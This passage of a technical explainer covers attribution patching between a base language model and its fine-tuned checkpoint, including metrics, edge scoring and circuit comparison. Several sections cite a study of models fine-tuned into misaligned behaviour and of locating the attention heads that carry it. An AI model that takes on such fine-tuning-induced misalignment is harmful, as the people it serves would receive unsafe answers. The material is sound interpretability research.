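Sun and colleagues' weight-based scan does need them. On Llama-3.1-8B, its peak memory use was about 40 GB for heads and 43 GB for neurons, 3 to 6 GB more than exact weight patching.

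The two checkpoints don't have to be in memory together. A researcher can run the donor on all the prompts, save its activations, unload it and then load the recipient. If the moral-feedback model has a residual stream of width 4,096, as Llama-3.1-8B does, its heads and MLP layers output about 262,000 numbers per token, or half a megabyte. A 100-token prompt takes 52 MB and 500 such prompts take 26 GB, which fits easily on a disk.

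These figures assume the researcher saves each head's output before the head's output matrix expands it to the full width of the stream. Saving the expanded vectors would take 32 times as much space for the heads.

This is simpler with a LoRA fine-tune if the adapter is still separate from the weights. One copy of the weights can then serve as both models, with the adapter on for one forward pass and off for the other. The backward pass must run on the recipient, so the adapter stays off when the base model is the recipient. With the configuration Loos and Eberle used, rank 32 on every linear layer, an adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 84 million parameters, or 1% of the model.

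### Absolute values and cancelling signs

The signed average over prompts estimates the average effect of the exact patch. Kramár and colleagues instead take the absolute value of the score on each prompt pair before averaging, so positive and negative effects don't cancel. The two methods can rank heads quite differently, as in this invented case with four prompts.

| Head | Scores on four prompts | Signed average | Average absolute value |
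|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | −0.3, −0.3, −0.3, −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 |

The signed ranking is A, B, C. The ranking by absolute value is B, C, A, and it doesn't show that C works against the change in behaviour.

Head B may well be the most interesting of the three. If raters approved of "wrong" for reading a diary and "fine" for returning a library book a day late, a head that learned their judgements should push towards "wrong" on the first prompt and "fine" on the second. If the metric is "wrong" minus "fine", the head's scores on these prompts would have opposite signs and cancel in the average. If the metric were the approved verdict minus the other one, the same head might score 0.5 on every prompt.

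Noise no longer cancels out when scores are averaged by absolute value. If a head's scores scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, its average absolute score settles near 0.08 however many prompts the researcher adds. Most heads in a fine-tuned model have effects about that small or smaller, so a ranking by absolute value could fill up with heads whose scores are merely noisy. It seems best to report both the signed and absolute averages and to look closely at heads that rank high on only one.

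Both averages miss cancellation within a single prompt. If a head scores 0.4 at a template token and −0.4 across the user's words, its total is zero, and only the per-token scores show its effects. The gradient can also combine a positive effect along the residual stream with a negative one through later blocks. Kramár and colleagues found that when the two nearly cancel, a small error in one of them can make an important component look negligible.

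Dividing by the behaviour gap can also distort a ranking. Sun and colleagues divide each prompt's score by that prompt's gap and then average the ratios. Suppose a head scores 0.5 on each of two prompts, whose gaps are 4 and 0.1. The ratios are 12.5% and 500%, which average to 256%, while the average score divided by the average gap is 24%. Dividing the averages is safer when the two checkpoints barely differ on some prompts.

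### Why the scores don't add up to the gap

In the worked example, a score of 1.0 was 40% of the gap. Even if every estimate were perfect, the other components' scores could add up to much more than the gap, or to less, so they need not make up the remaining 60%.

Suppose an early component E feeds a later component L, and the metric is the sum of their outputs. Fine-tuning raises E's output from 0 to 1. L multiplies E's output by 1 in the base model and by 3 in the fine-tuned model. The metric is therefore 0 in the base model and 1 + 3 = 4 in the fine-tuned model.

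| Direction | Score of E | Score of L | Sum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned into base | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Base into fine-tuned, sign flipped | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 |

This example has no curvature, so every score equals the effect of the exact patch. The sum in the first row is too high because it counts E's effect through L twice. Patching E's fine-tuned output into the base model adds 1 directly and another 1 through L. L's fine-tuned output already reflects the change in E, so L's score counts the contribution through L again.

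The second row differs because the recipient keeps its own later weights. In the base model, L multiplies E's new output by 1, so E's score excludes what the fine-tuned L would do with that output. In the fine-tuned model, restoring E's old output removes what L would have tripled, so the whole effect disappears.

The direct contributions, 1 from E and 3 from L, add up to the gap. The surplus in each row is E's contribution through the recipient's version of L. If E's effect through L were negative, as when a later component counteracts an earlier one, the sum would fall short of the gap. It can also fall short when full fine-tuning has changed the output matrix, because copying activations does not transfer that change.

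Nanda points out that components in the same layer don't feed into one another, so an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores, and an MLP layer's score is the sum of its neurons' scores. Adding the scores of a head in layer 7 and a head in layer 8 risks double counting, because the first can feed into the second. A chart of fine-tuning's effect by layer is therefore reasonable as long as nobody reads each layer's score as its share of the gap.

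### From two prompts to two checkpoints

Nanda devised attribution patching during an unfinished project at Anthropic and gives much of the credit to Chris Olah, Catherine Olsson, Nelson Elhage and Tristan Hume. The method was designed for two prompts in one model. It subtracts the activations on a corrupted prompt from those on a clean one and multiplies the difference by the gradient on the corrupted prompt. Kramár and colleagues trace the approximation behind it to neural-network papers from 2016 and 2017.

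Nanda recommends using the method to shortlist components, which can then be tested with exact patches. Missing an important component is a worse error here than listing an unimportant one, since the exact patches will rule out the unimportant ones. Nanda also warns that the estimate is decent for small pieces such as head outputs but bad for the whole residual stream.

Comparing two checkpoints takes the same arithmetic and the same number of passes as comparing two prompts. When the base model is the recipient, it takes the place of the corrupted prompt, and the fine-tuned model takes the place of the clean one. Published formulas can look reversed because Kramár and colleagues patch in the opposite direction from Nanda and take the gradient on the clean prompt.

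But activation differences between checkpoints mean something different from those between prompts. One of Nanda's prompt pairs consists of "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" and the same sentence with "Mary" as the giver. The texts are identical up to the second clause, so every activation before that point is the same and scores exactly zero. Between two checkpoints, any activation at any token may differ from the first changed weight onwards, including activations that have nothing to do with moral verdicts. Researchers comparing checkpoints can't choose what to hold constant, as they can when writing a prompt pair, because training has already determined what changed.

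The gradients also mean something different when patching between two checkpoints. The two directions use different weights on the same sentence, whereas patching between two prompts uses the same weights on different sentences. A disagreement between the two directions may therefore come from the later weights alone, as it did with E and L.

Two checkpoints also force a choice that makes no difference within one model. A head computes an output $o$ and multiplies it by an output matrix $W$ before adding it to the stream. A researcher can copy $o$ and let the recipient apply its own matrix, or copy the finished vector $oW$. With two prompts these are the same patch. With the base model as recipient, the score for the finished vector is

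$$(o^F W^F - o^B W^B)\cdot g = (o^F - o^B)W^B\cdot g + o^F(W^F - W^B)\cdot g.$$

The first term on the right is the score for copying $o$, and the second is the effect of the change in the head's output matrix. Copying the finished vector therefore captures more of what training did to the head than copying $o$ does. Similarly, copying a neuron's activation misses changes to its output weights, because the activation passes through the recipient's weights. When attribution scores are compared with exact patches, both methods must copy the same quantity.

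The gradient form also makes the control for disruption in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* very cheap. If $x'$ is the other arithmetic problem, subtracting the same-problem score gives

$$\big(a_c^D(x') - a_c^R(x)\big)\cdot g - \big(a_c^D(x) - a_c^R(x)\big)\cdot g = \big(a_c^D(x') - a_c^D(x)\big)\cdot g.$$

The recipient's activation cancels, leaving the change in the donor's activation between the two problems, weighted by the recipient's gradient. This tests whether the recipient can use a distinction present in the donor's activations. It does not measure how fine-tuning changed the component.

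### Published uses between checkpoints

Very few studies have used the activation score between a base model and its fine-tuned version. Sun and colleagues define it most clearly, in the supplement to *Weight Patching*. They subtract the base activation from the fine-tuned activation on the same prompt, multiply the difference by the base model's gradient, and divide by the behaviour gap. Their metric is the cosine similarity between an internal state and a direction associated with following an instruction. But they rely mainly on the weight-based score for their scans and test only that score against exact patching, so their results don't show how accurate the activation score is.

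Some studies use a similar method but compare activations with zero instead of with the other checkpoint's activations. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, trained a crosscoder on a reasoning model and its base. They then estimated how much each of the crosscoder's 32,768 features contributed to the reasoning model's probability of writing "wait", a word that often precedes a change of approach. Each score multiplies the feature's activation by a gradient to estimate the effect of switching the feature off. A feature can therefore score high even if fine-tuning did not change it.

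Their follow-up test only partly supports the scores. Strengthening the 50 features with the most negative scores delayed the first "wait", as expected. Strengthening the 50 with the most positive scores should have made it come sooner, but also delayed it slightly. Troitskii and colleagues attribute this to strengthening the features too much.

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) compared pretraining checkpoints on subject-verb agreement. They used integrated gradients to estimate the effect of removing each feature in each checkpoint, then divided each absolute effect by the sum of that feature's absolute effects across checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, a feature for the word fragment "man" had shares of 0.52 after 1 billion tokens of training, 0.01 after 4 billion and 0.46 after 286 billion. These shares show when a model uses a feature, but they discard the sign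 of its effect. In a comparison of two checkpoints, a feature that helped in one and did equal harm in the other would get 0.5 in each, as would a feature that helped equally in both.

Other recent papers each use half of the method. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) studies several post-training methods, but computes its attribution scores by comparing harmful with harmless prompts. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses attribution patching to find the heads behind features identified by comparing models. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) swaps activations between a base model and a preference-tuned one on the same text, but it uses exact patches, one layer at a time.

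Examples may be scarce because exact patching is often practical. Scanning whole layers of a 32-layer model takes only 32 exact patches per prompt, and Haseeb and Tahir were able to patch several hundred heads. Scanning single neurons at single tokens is hard without the gradient, but published scans between checkpoints have rarely been that detailed.

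## What should the score measure when the behaviour is a judgement or a whole answer?

Attribution patching needs a metric with a gradient. For the diary prompt, the logit of "wrong" minus the logit of "fine" works well because the sentence stops where the next word should be a verdict. But if a user asked the same question in a chat, the fine-tuned model might write three paragraphs without using either word. A judge could rate those paragraphs, but the rating has no usable gradient because the model picks each word by sampling. So the metric has to be a differentiable substitute for the behaviour, and different substitutes can give high scores to different components.

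### Two answer words

The simplest substitute is the logit difference used so far,

$$m = z_{\text{wrong}} - z_{\text{fine}}.$$

The metric's gradient is 1 for the first logit, −1 for the second and 0 for the logits of all other words, so it would miss most of the change if fine-tuning mainly taught the model to say "unacceptable".

For a judgement, the score can compare the total probabilities of two lists of words. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) patched between two prompts in GPT-2 small. They measured subject-verb agreement as the total probability of the verbs that agreed with the subject minus the total probability of those that did not. The same method would work for moral verdicts, using lists of disapproving and approving words.

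Probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1, however, which distorts gradients. Suppose "wrong" and "fine" are the only likely continuations of the diary prompt. Between the base and fine-tuned models, the probability of "wrong" minus that of "fine" rises from −0.46 to 0.91, a change of 1.37. The slope in the fine-tuned model predicts a fall of only 0.36 on the way back, about a quarter of the true figure. It is safer to compare the two lists on a log scale:

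$$m = \log\sum_{v\in\text{disapproving}} e^{z_v} - \log\sum_{v\in\text{approving}} e^{z_v}.$$

With one word in each list, this is the logit difference again.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* reports nearly identical relative errors for several output metrics in tests within single models. The errors were similar because the activation changes were small enough for each metric to be approximately linear. Fine-tuning can cause larger activation changes.

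### One written answer against another

For longer answers, a researcher can write two in advance and measure which one the model finds more likely. Haseeb and Tahir did this with pairs of aligned and misaligned answers. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model gives to the $i$-th token of an answer after reading the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. For an answer $A$ with $n$ tokens, the length-normalised log-likelihood is

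$$L(A) = \frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_n}{n},$$

and the metric is $L(A_{\text{misaligned}}) - L(A_{\text{aligned}})$. Without the division by length, a 60-token answer would usually lose to a 20-token one simply because every extra token lowers the total.

Haseeb and Tahir used this preference to measure the effects of fine-tuning and of exact patches, but it also has a gradient, so it could be used for attribution patching. The attribution score would be the score on the misaligned answer minus the score on the aligned one, which would take twice as many passes per prompt. At the prompt tokens, only the gradients differ between the two calculations. A component's activation difference is the same in both because later tokens cannot affect earlier positions.

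Averaging over tokens can dilute the verdict. Two 100-token answers might be identical except that one says "wrong" where the other says "fine". If fine-tuning shifts the logit difference at that word by 4, that adds only 0.04 to the metric. The words that follow may add little, because both checkpoints may assign them similar probabilities once the verdict is in the text. In answers that also differ in tone, small shifts at the other 99 tokens could easily outweigh the shift at the verdict.

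The result also depends on which model wrote the answers. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice wrote both answers in all of Haseeb and Tahir's pairs, including those they used to test the finance and sports models. They acknowledge that this may favour the medical model's way of writing.

### Divergence from the other model's predictions

The KL divergence requires no word lists or prepared pairs of answers. It compares the recipient's probabilities for the next token, $p^R$, with the donor's, $p^D$:

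$$\mathrm{KL}(p^D\,\|\,p^R) = \sum_v p^D(v)\log\frac{p^D(v)}{p^R(v)}.$$

For a whole answer, one can average this quantity over the answer's tokens. Sun and colleagues use its negative, with the fine-tuned model as donor, so a higher value means a closer match.

The donor's probabilities are constants here, and $\log p^R(v)$ is $z_v$ minus the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentiated logits. Differentiating with respect to one of the recipient's logits therefore gives

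$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial z_v} = p^R(v) - p^D(v).$$

The gradient is largest for words on which the two models disagree most.

Measuring how far a patch moves the recipient from its own unpatched output works for exact patching, but with attribution patching it makes every score zero. Before the patch, the two distributions in the formula are identical, so the gradient is $p^R(v) - p^R(v) = 0$ for every word. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, explain that KL divergence cannot be negative, so the unpatched model is at a minimum, where the slope is zero in every direction. They used metrics such as the logit difference instead.

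Averaging gradients along a path, as integrated gradients does, also avoids the problem because most of the path lies away from the bottom. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, give this as one reason for choosing such a method. They scored each checkpoint separately by comparing two prompts within it.

The same mistake can occur in a comparison of checkpoints if the researcher reverses the direction of patching without changing the metric's target, which must always be the donor's output. Divergence from the fine-tuned model's predictions is a good metric while the base model is the recipient. If the fine-tuned model becomes the recipient and the metric stays the same, the target is the recipient's own output, and every score is zero.

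Even with the right target, the slope overestimates large effects. If "wrong" and "fine" are the only likely words, the divergence between the diary checkpoints is 1.07. The slope in the base model predicts that closing the whole gap would take 2.73 off the divergence, which cannot fall below zero. For a component that moves the logit difference by 0.4, the estimate is about 6% too high.

The larger drawback is that KL divergence measures everything fine-tuning changed at that token, including changes unrelated to the behaviour. For example, if the fine-tuned model has also learned to begin its verdicts with "considered", as in "considered wrong", the KL divergence will include that change too.

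| Next word | Base | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned minus base |
|---|---|---|---|
| "wrong" | 0.2 | 0.3 | +0.1 |
| "fine" | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| "considered" | 0.2 | 0.6 | +0.4 |

A component that raises the logit of "considered" would score four times as high as one that raises "wrong" by the same amount. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, assess the metric similarly for two prompts. They recommend it where several answers are acceptable or the text is open-ended, but note that it discards the direction of the change. With the donor as target, the sign still shows whether a patch brings the recipient closer to the donor, but not whether the verdict or the phrasing is responsible.

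Hanna and colleagues found that, in one of their tasks, choosing connections by scores based on KL divergence gave a set that performed better than the sets chosen by exact patching. They suspect this was partly because the set left out important heads that work against the task.

KL divergence has the advantage of applying equally to a one-word choice and a long answer. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) needed to score both in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They trained LoRA adapters for Qwen3-32B to choose between products on behalf of fictional characters with hidden preferences. They then asked each model to report the five weights behind its choices, which it had not been trained to do. To score an adapter, they turned it on gradually and used integrated gradients to attribute the change in predictions to the adapter's parts.

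In the 32 models that reported their preferences accurately, the scores for choosing and for reporting both peaked at layer 38. In another 32 models, which chose just as well but reported badly, the scores for reporting still peaked at layer 38 but those for choosing peaked at layer 49. The cosine similarity between the two sets of scores averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others, although individual models varied widely. Similarly, in the moral-feedback model, the components that produce the word "wrong" may differ from those that produce its explanation.

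### Similarity to an internal direction

The metric can also be computed from the model's internal activations. If a direction in the residual stream corresponds to the behaviour, the researcher can measure how closely the recipient's state aligns with that direction, without choosing any output words.

Sun and colleagues built such a direction for instructions like "write in capital letters". They ran the fine-tuned model on pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they included the instruction, and averaged the difference in the residual stream at a chosen token. This gave one candidate vector per layer. They then added each vector to the base model and kept the one that best restored instruction-following. This vector $v$ is the anchor, and the metric is the similarity between $v$ and the residual stream $h$ at the same layer and token.

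They then divide each effect by the gap between the two models:

$$\frac{\mathrm{sim}(h_{\text{patched}}, v) - \mathrm{sim}(h_{\text{base}}, v)}{\mathrm{sim}(h_{\text{fine-tuned}}, v) - \mathrm{sim}(h_{\text{base}}, v)}.$$

If the similarity is 0.10 in the base model and 0.30 in the fine-tuned one, a patch that raises it to 0.15 scores 25%. This puts tasks with different gaps on a common scale.

Components above the anchor layer cannot affect the metric, so they all score zero. For those components, Sun and colleagues used KL divergence from the fine-tuned model instead. The method also depends on finding a usable direction, and only six types of instruction in their benchmark produced one that was strong enough.

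No single instruction turns misalignment on or off, so Haseeb and Tahir derived a direction for it from 50 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers. They ran each fine-tuned model on these answers, averaged the residual stream over each answer's tokens, and took the mean difference between the two kinds. Their metric is the cosine similarity between this direction and the layer 23 state at the last prompt token, before the model generates an answer. Fine-tuning raised this similarity by only 0.07 to 0.09.

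Cosine similarity introduces a distortion of its own. For a state $h$ and a direction $\hat v$ of length 1, the gradient is

$$\nabla_h \cos(h,\hat v) = \frac{\hat v - \cos(h,\hat v)\,\hat h}{\lVert h\rVert},$$

where $\hat h$ is $h$ scaled to length 1. Suppose $h$ has length 10 and a cosine of 0.1 with $\hat v$, and a patch adds a vector of length 5 at right angles to both. The gradient predicts no change, but the longer state has a cosine of 0.089. That drop of 0.011 is more than a tenth of the gaps Haseeb and Tahir measured. The dot product $h\cdot\hat v$ avoids this error, though it also rises when the whole state merely grows longer.

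### What else the direction may encode

A direction built from pairs includes every consistent difference between the two members of each pair. If the misaligned answers are blunter or more confident than the aligned ones, a head that controls tone will score high. Haseeb and Tahir say their direction may encode content or style, and treat it as a way to find candidate heads rather than a measure of misalignment. Sun and colleagues' pairs control for topic, but only one prompt in each pair contains the words of the instruction. Their vector could therefore partly represent those words rather than the decision to follow them.

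As a partial check, Haseeb and Tahir added the direction to the sports model, and misaligned answers rose from 30 to 48 out of 80. The direction influences the behaviour, but it may also influence tone. They also reverted the medical model's top five heads in a version trained on good medical advice. That version's preference between the fixed answers barely moved, from −0.151 to −0.147, so these heads do not simply carry the effect of any medical fine-tuning.

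For moral verdicts, a researcher could write pairs that give the same verdict in two tones and build a second direction from them. A head that scores high on both directions is probably responding to tone, at least in part.

### Fixed text and free writing

Both checkpoints must process the same tokens in the answer as well as the prompt. If each generated its own answer, the twelfth token might be "privacy" in one and "harmless" in the other, and the activation difference would reflect the different words as well as the training. Researchers therefore use teacher forcing, which supplies the answer one token at a time regardless of what the model would have generated. When Haseeb and Tahir patched heads during free generation, they had both models process the text the patched model had generated so far.

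The supplied text affects the scores. An answer written by the fine-tuned model conditions the base model on text it might never have produced, and an answer written by the base model does the same to the fine-tuned model. Scoring both kinds of answer would show whether a component's rank depends on which model wrote the text.

A preference between fixed answers can also be a poor guide to what a model writes. On the nine test prompts, Haseeb and Tahir's three fine-tuned models had almost no average preference between the misaligned and aligned answers, with margins of −0.009, 0.013 and −0.022. Yet when they wrote freely, 39% to 51% of their answers were misaligned. The averages hide strong preferences on individual prompts, from −0.38 to 0.62, but the more basic reason for the mismatch is that the metric compares only two of an enormous number of possible answers. A model may give both a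 low probability and write a third that is just as harmful as the misaligned one. In free writing, the model's early words also affect everything it writes after them, while the wording of the fixed answers is set in advance.

Changes in the preference may be more informative than its level. Reverting the three shared heads lowered the margin by 0.06 in the medical model, 0.10 in the sports model and 0.12 in the finance model. Reverting each model's top five heads also reduced misaligned free writing least in the medical model, more in the sports model and most in the finance model. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but attribution patching estimates changes in a metric, so it depends on changes in the preference matching changes in free writing. Exact patches to the highest-scoring components during free generation can test whether they match.

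## How are edges scored, and how does this differ from comparing two circuits?

A high component score doesn't show how the component's output takes effect, because every later component receives that output through the residual stream. A head in layer 10 might raise the logit of "wrong" directly, or it might change what a head in layer 20 attends to. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores each of these routes separately.

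### From components to edges

An edge runs from a sender to a receiver. To patch it exactly, a researcher replaces the sender's output in that one receiver's input and leaves it unchanged everywhere else. EAP estimates the effect by multiplying the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input. For a clean prompt $x$ and a corrupted prompt $x'$ in one model, the score that Syed and colleagues introduced is

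$$s_{u\to v} = \big(a_u(x') - a_u(x)\big)\cdot \nabla_{h_v} m(x),$$

where $u$ is the sender, $v$ is the receiver and $h_v$ is the receiver's input. They take the absolute value and average it over prompt pairs.

For two checkpoints, with the base model as recipient, the score becomes

$$s_{u\to v}^{F\to B}(x) = \big(a_u^F(x) - a_u^B(x)\big)\cdot \nabla_{h_v} m_B(x).$$

Here $a_u$ must be the full-width vector that the sender adds to the residual stream, so the score includes any change in the sender's output matrix.

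An attention head has three inputs. The query and key inputs determine where it attends, and the value input determines what it copies, so each earlier component has three edges to each later head. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges by this count, and the moral-feedback model would have about 1.6 million. Patching each of the moral-feedback model's edges exactly on 500 prompts would take about 800 million runs. EAP needs only the forward and backward passes of an ordinary component scan, plus many more dot products.

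A component's score is the sum of the scores of its outgoing edges, as long as no absolute values are taken first. Effects through different receivers can therefore cancel in the component score, as effects at different tokens can, so seeing the effect through each receiver requires the edge scores.

Subtracting the scores of a component's incoming edges from its component score gives a rough idea of how much its own training contributed. In the earlier example, L multiplied E's output by 1 in the base model and by 3 in the fine-tuned one. With the base model as recipient, the edge from E to L scores 1 and L's component score is 3, so the other 2 must come from the change in L itself. This partly answers Sun and colleagues' objection that a component may only be passing on earlier changes, although in a real model the remainder also includes errors from curvature.

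However, edge scores between checkpoints can miss a new connection. If training only made L more sensitive to E's output, the edge from E to L scores zero in both patching directions, because that output is the same in both models. The effect appears on the edges leaving L instead.

### The first test of EAP

Syed and colleagues tested EAP in 2023 against Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC), which works through a model and removes edges whose exact patches barely affect the metric. The remaining edges form a circuit, a small part of the network that accounts for most of its behaviour on a task. The tasks were completing a sentence with the right name, choosing a later year and filling in the documentation of a Python function. Each test used a pair of prompts within one small model.

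The benchmark measured how well each method recovered circuits that researchers had already worked out by hand. EAP did best on two tasks and ACDC on the third. This is surprising because EAP only estimates the effects of the patches that ACDC runs, and its estimates weren't accurate. On the Python task, the EAP scores explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and tended to be about twice as large. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept worked better than EAP alone, which supports using EAP to make a shortlist.

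### Averaging the gradient along a path

EAP takes the gradient at one end of the patch, so it misses any curvature on the way. Integrated gradients takes it at several points between the two states and averages the results. For a metric that depends on a state moving from $a$ to $b$, the underlying identity is

$$m(b) - m(a) = (b-a)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla m\big(a + t(b-a)\big)\,dt.$$

For the diary prompt with the probability metric, the slope in the fine-tuned model predicts only about a quarter of the true fall of 1.37. Dividing the change in the logit difference into five equal steps and averaging the slopes at their midpoints gives 1.37.

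EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna and colleagues introduced, uses an averaged gradient in the edge score. In its usual form, the path runs between the input embeddings of the two prompts, the vectors with which their tokens enter the first layer. If these are $e$ and $e'$, the score is

$$\big(a_u(x') - a_u(x)\big)\cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla_{h_v} m\Big(e + \tfrac{k}{n}(e'-e)\Big).$$

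The model runs forward and backward once on each blend of the two prompts, and all the edges share those runs. Wang and colleagues used five steps. Because the whole prompt changes along this path, the average gradient still only approximates the effect of patching one edge.

Between checkpoints, the usual path between $e$ and $e'$ can have zero length. Both models process the same prompt, so if training left the embeddings unchanged, as LoRA often does, $e$ and $e'$ are identical. Every point on the path is then the original prompt, all the gradients are the same, and EAP-IG gives exactly the same scores as EAP but takes several times the compute. If full fine-tuning has changed the embeddings, the path has some length, but it covers only the change in the embeddings, not the changes in the other weights.

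A version for two checkpoints must therefore interpolate something else. One option is to keep the recipient's weights and move its activations step by step towards the donor's. Moving one component at a time follows the exact patch but requires separate runs for each component.

The other option is to interpolate the weights, which for a LoRA fine-tune means gradually scaling up the adapter, as Atkinson and colleagues did. The later layers then also change along the path, so the average gradient is not the gradient of either checkpoint. If E's output and L's multiplier both change steadily, the edge from E to L scores 2, halfway between the 1 and 3 it scores when patching in each direction.

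One can also multiply each weight's change by its own average gradient. In the same example, E's weights then score 3 and L's score 1, which add up to the gap of 4. This divides the gap consistently among components, but neither score predicts the effect of a patch.

### Finding a circuit in each checkpoint

Studies of fine-tuning more often find a circuit in each checkpoint by comparing clean and corrupted prompts, then compare the circuits. They don't patch activations from one checkpoint into the other.

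Wang and colleagues applied this design to five kinds of arithmetic problem: addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, number sequences, least common multiples, and linear functions. They chose these because the base model, Pythia-1.4B, was bad at them. It got 16% to 40% right before fine-tuning, with addition and subtraction limited to numbers up to 300. After fine-tuning with rank-32 LoRA, it got 80.5% to 98.6% right.

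The researchers looked for circuits in the base model and at ten points during fine-tuning. Each time, they scored the edges with EAP-IG, using corrupted problems that might have a minus sign in place of a plus sign or one altered term in a sequence, and kept the top 5% of edges. By their measure, these circuits reproduced more than 80% of the full model's performance on most tasks, even before fine-tuning.

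Wang and colleagues measured change by counting the nodes (components) and edges that differed between successive checkpoints, dividing each count by the number in the original circuit, and averaging over training. Edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. Most of the added and deleted edges were in the middle layers, and the early layers barely changed. Edges also changed more than nodes in GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B, and under full fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly reorganises the connections between components.

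Part of that difference may come from how they counted. A component can have hundreds of edges and stays in the circuit as long as one of them does, so the list of nodes would be more stable than the list of edges even if the changes were random. Comparing two circuits found in the same checkpoint with different prompts would show how much turnover to expect without training. Wang and colleagues did perturb their prompts, and found that circuits were more stable in the trained models than in a randomly initialised one, but they did not subtract the variation from the prompts from the change rates.

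The follow-up experiment is better evidence that the edge changes are informative. The researchers gave rank-32 LoRA adapters to the five layers whose edges had changed most and rank-8 adapters to the others, then trained again. Accuracy on number sequences was 92.2%, compared with 81.7% when the five layers were chosen at random. The advantage was 5.2 percentage points for addition and subtraction, and between 0.5 and 2.2 points for the other three tasks.

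### Why subtracting two sets of scores is not a causal test

It is tempting to score every edge in both checkpoints and subtract. For one component or edge, let $X$ be the difference in activation between the clean and corrupted prompts and let $Y$ be the gradient, with subscript 0 for the base model and 1 for the fine-tuned one. The change in the score is

$$X_1Y_1 - X_0Y_0 = (X_1-X_0)Y_0 + X_0(Y_1-Y_0) + (X_1-X_0)(Y_1-Y_0).$$

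The first term is the change in how differently the component responds to the two prompts, weighted by the base model's gradient. The second is the change in the metric's sensitivity to the component, which can result entirely from changes in later layers. The third is nonzero only when both the response difference and the sensitivity have changed.

The total does not estimate the effect of any patch between the checkpoints. The table shows how much the two quantities can differ, using three invented components that each have a single number as their activation. The last column is the attribution score for copying the fine-tuned activation into the base model on the clean prompt.

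| What training changed | Activations in base (clean, corrupted) | Activations in fine-tuned (clean, corrupted) | Gradient, base → fine-tuned | Change in within-model score | Score between checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only later layers | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 → 3 | +2 | 0 |
| The output, equally on both prompts | 1, 0 | 3, 2 | 1 → 1 | 0 | +2 |
| The output on one prompt, and later layers | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1 → 0.5 | 0 | +1 |

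The first component would stand out in a comparison of circuits, but patching it between checkpoints changes nothing because its activations are identical in both. The second could easily occur in the moral-feedback model. If training made a head push towards "wrong" by the same amount for every act, the diary prompt and a harmless alternative would shift equally, and subtracting one from the other would cancel the shift.

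Comparing circuits can also reveal things that EAP between checkpoints misses on an edge, such as L having become more sensitive to E. It shows how each model uses the difference between two prompts, which a researcher may well want to know. But to claim that a component carries the change from one model to the other, the researcher still needs to patch between them.

*Beyond Static Interpretability* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) used almost the same expansion to predict which components would matter after fine-tuning. It kept the first two terms and dropped the third, which is reasonable for a tiny update. The third term is about 0.5% of the total change if $X$ and $Y$ both grow by 1%, but one third of it if both double.

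To extrapolate from a tiny update to a finished model, they trained on 1% of the data at 1% of the usual learning rate. They then extended the resulting weight change in the same direction by a range of distances, estimated the scores there and averaged them. Even for the highest-ranked components, the extrapolated part was at least ten times the base model's own score.

On four simple tasks, such as completing a sentence with the right name or pronoun, the base model's top 50 components or neurons had only 18% to 26% in common with those of a fully fine-tuned Mistral-7B. The predicted top 50 had more in common, at 28% to 36%, but still missed about two-thirds of the fine-tuned model's list.

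Because the overlap is low, it could be misleading to find a circuit in the base model and assume that fine-tuning will act on it. In an arithmetic experiment, Chen, Zhu and Wang trained only the 20% of neurons that ranked highest. Accuracy was 56% with neurons chosen from the base model and 99% with neurons chosen from the prediction. Some of the disagreement between the lists could still be noise, because the repeated runs varied the random seeds, the training sample and the extrapolation distance, but not the prompts used to score the components.

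### How much do circuits vary without fine-tuning?

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the choice of prompts changes the circuit found. For each model and task, they drew 100 datasets from the original by sampling with replacement, then found a circuit in each with EAP-IG. They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. It is 1 for identical circuits, and about 0.33 when two circuits of equal size share half their edges.

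| Task | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a later year | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Completing a sentence with the right name | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Matching verb to subject | 0.66 | 0.69 |

Each figure compares circuits within one checkpoint, so fine-tuning did not cause the differences. A Jaccard index of 0.35 between the base and instruction-tuned circuits for the name task would therefore not, by itself, be evidence that fine-tuning had changed anything.

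The average over all models and tasks was 0.561, but this includes a perfect 1.00 for verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the circuit had one edge. Without that result, the average is 0.50. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and none of the other results reached it.

The Llama circuits were also tiny and often matched the full model poorly. For the name task, most had between 3 and 12 edges, and they gave a different answer from the full model on about two-thirds of the prompts. When circuits are this small, replacing one or two borderline edges greatly changes their Jaccard index. Wang and colleagues kept thousands of edges, so these figures may overstate the noise in their comparison.

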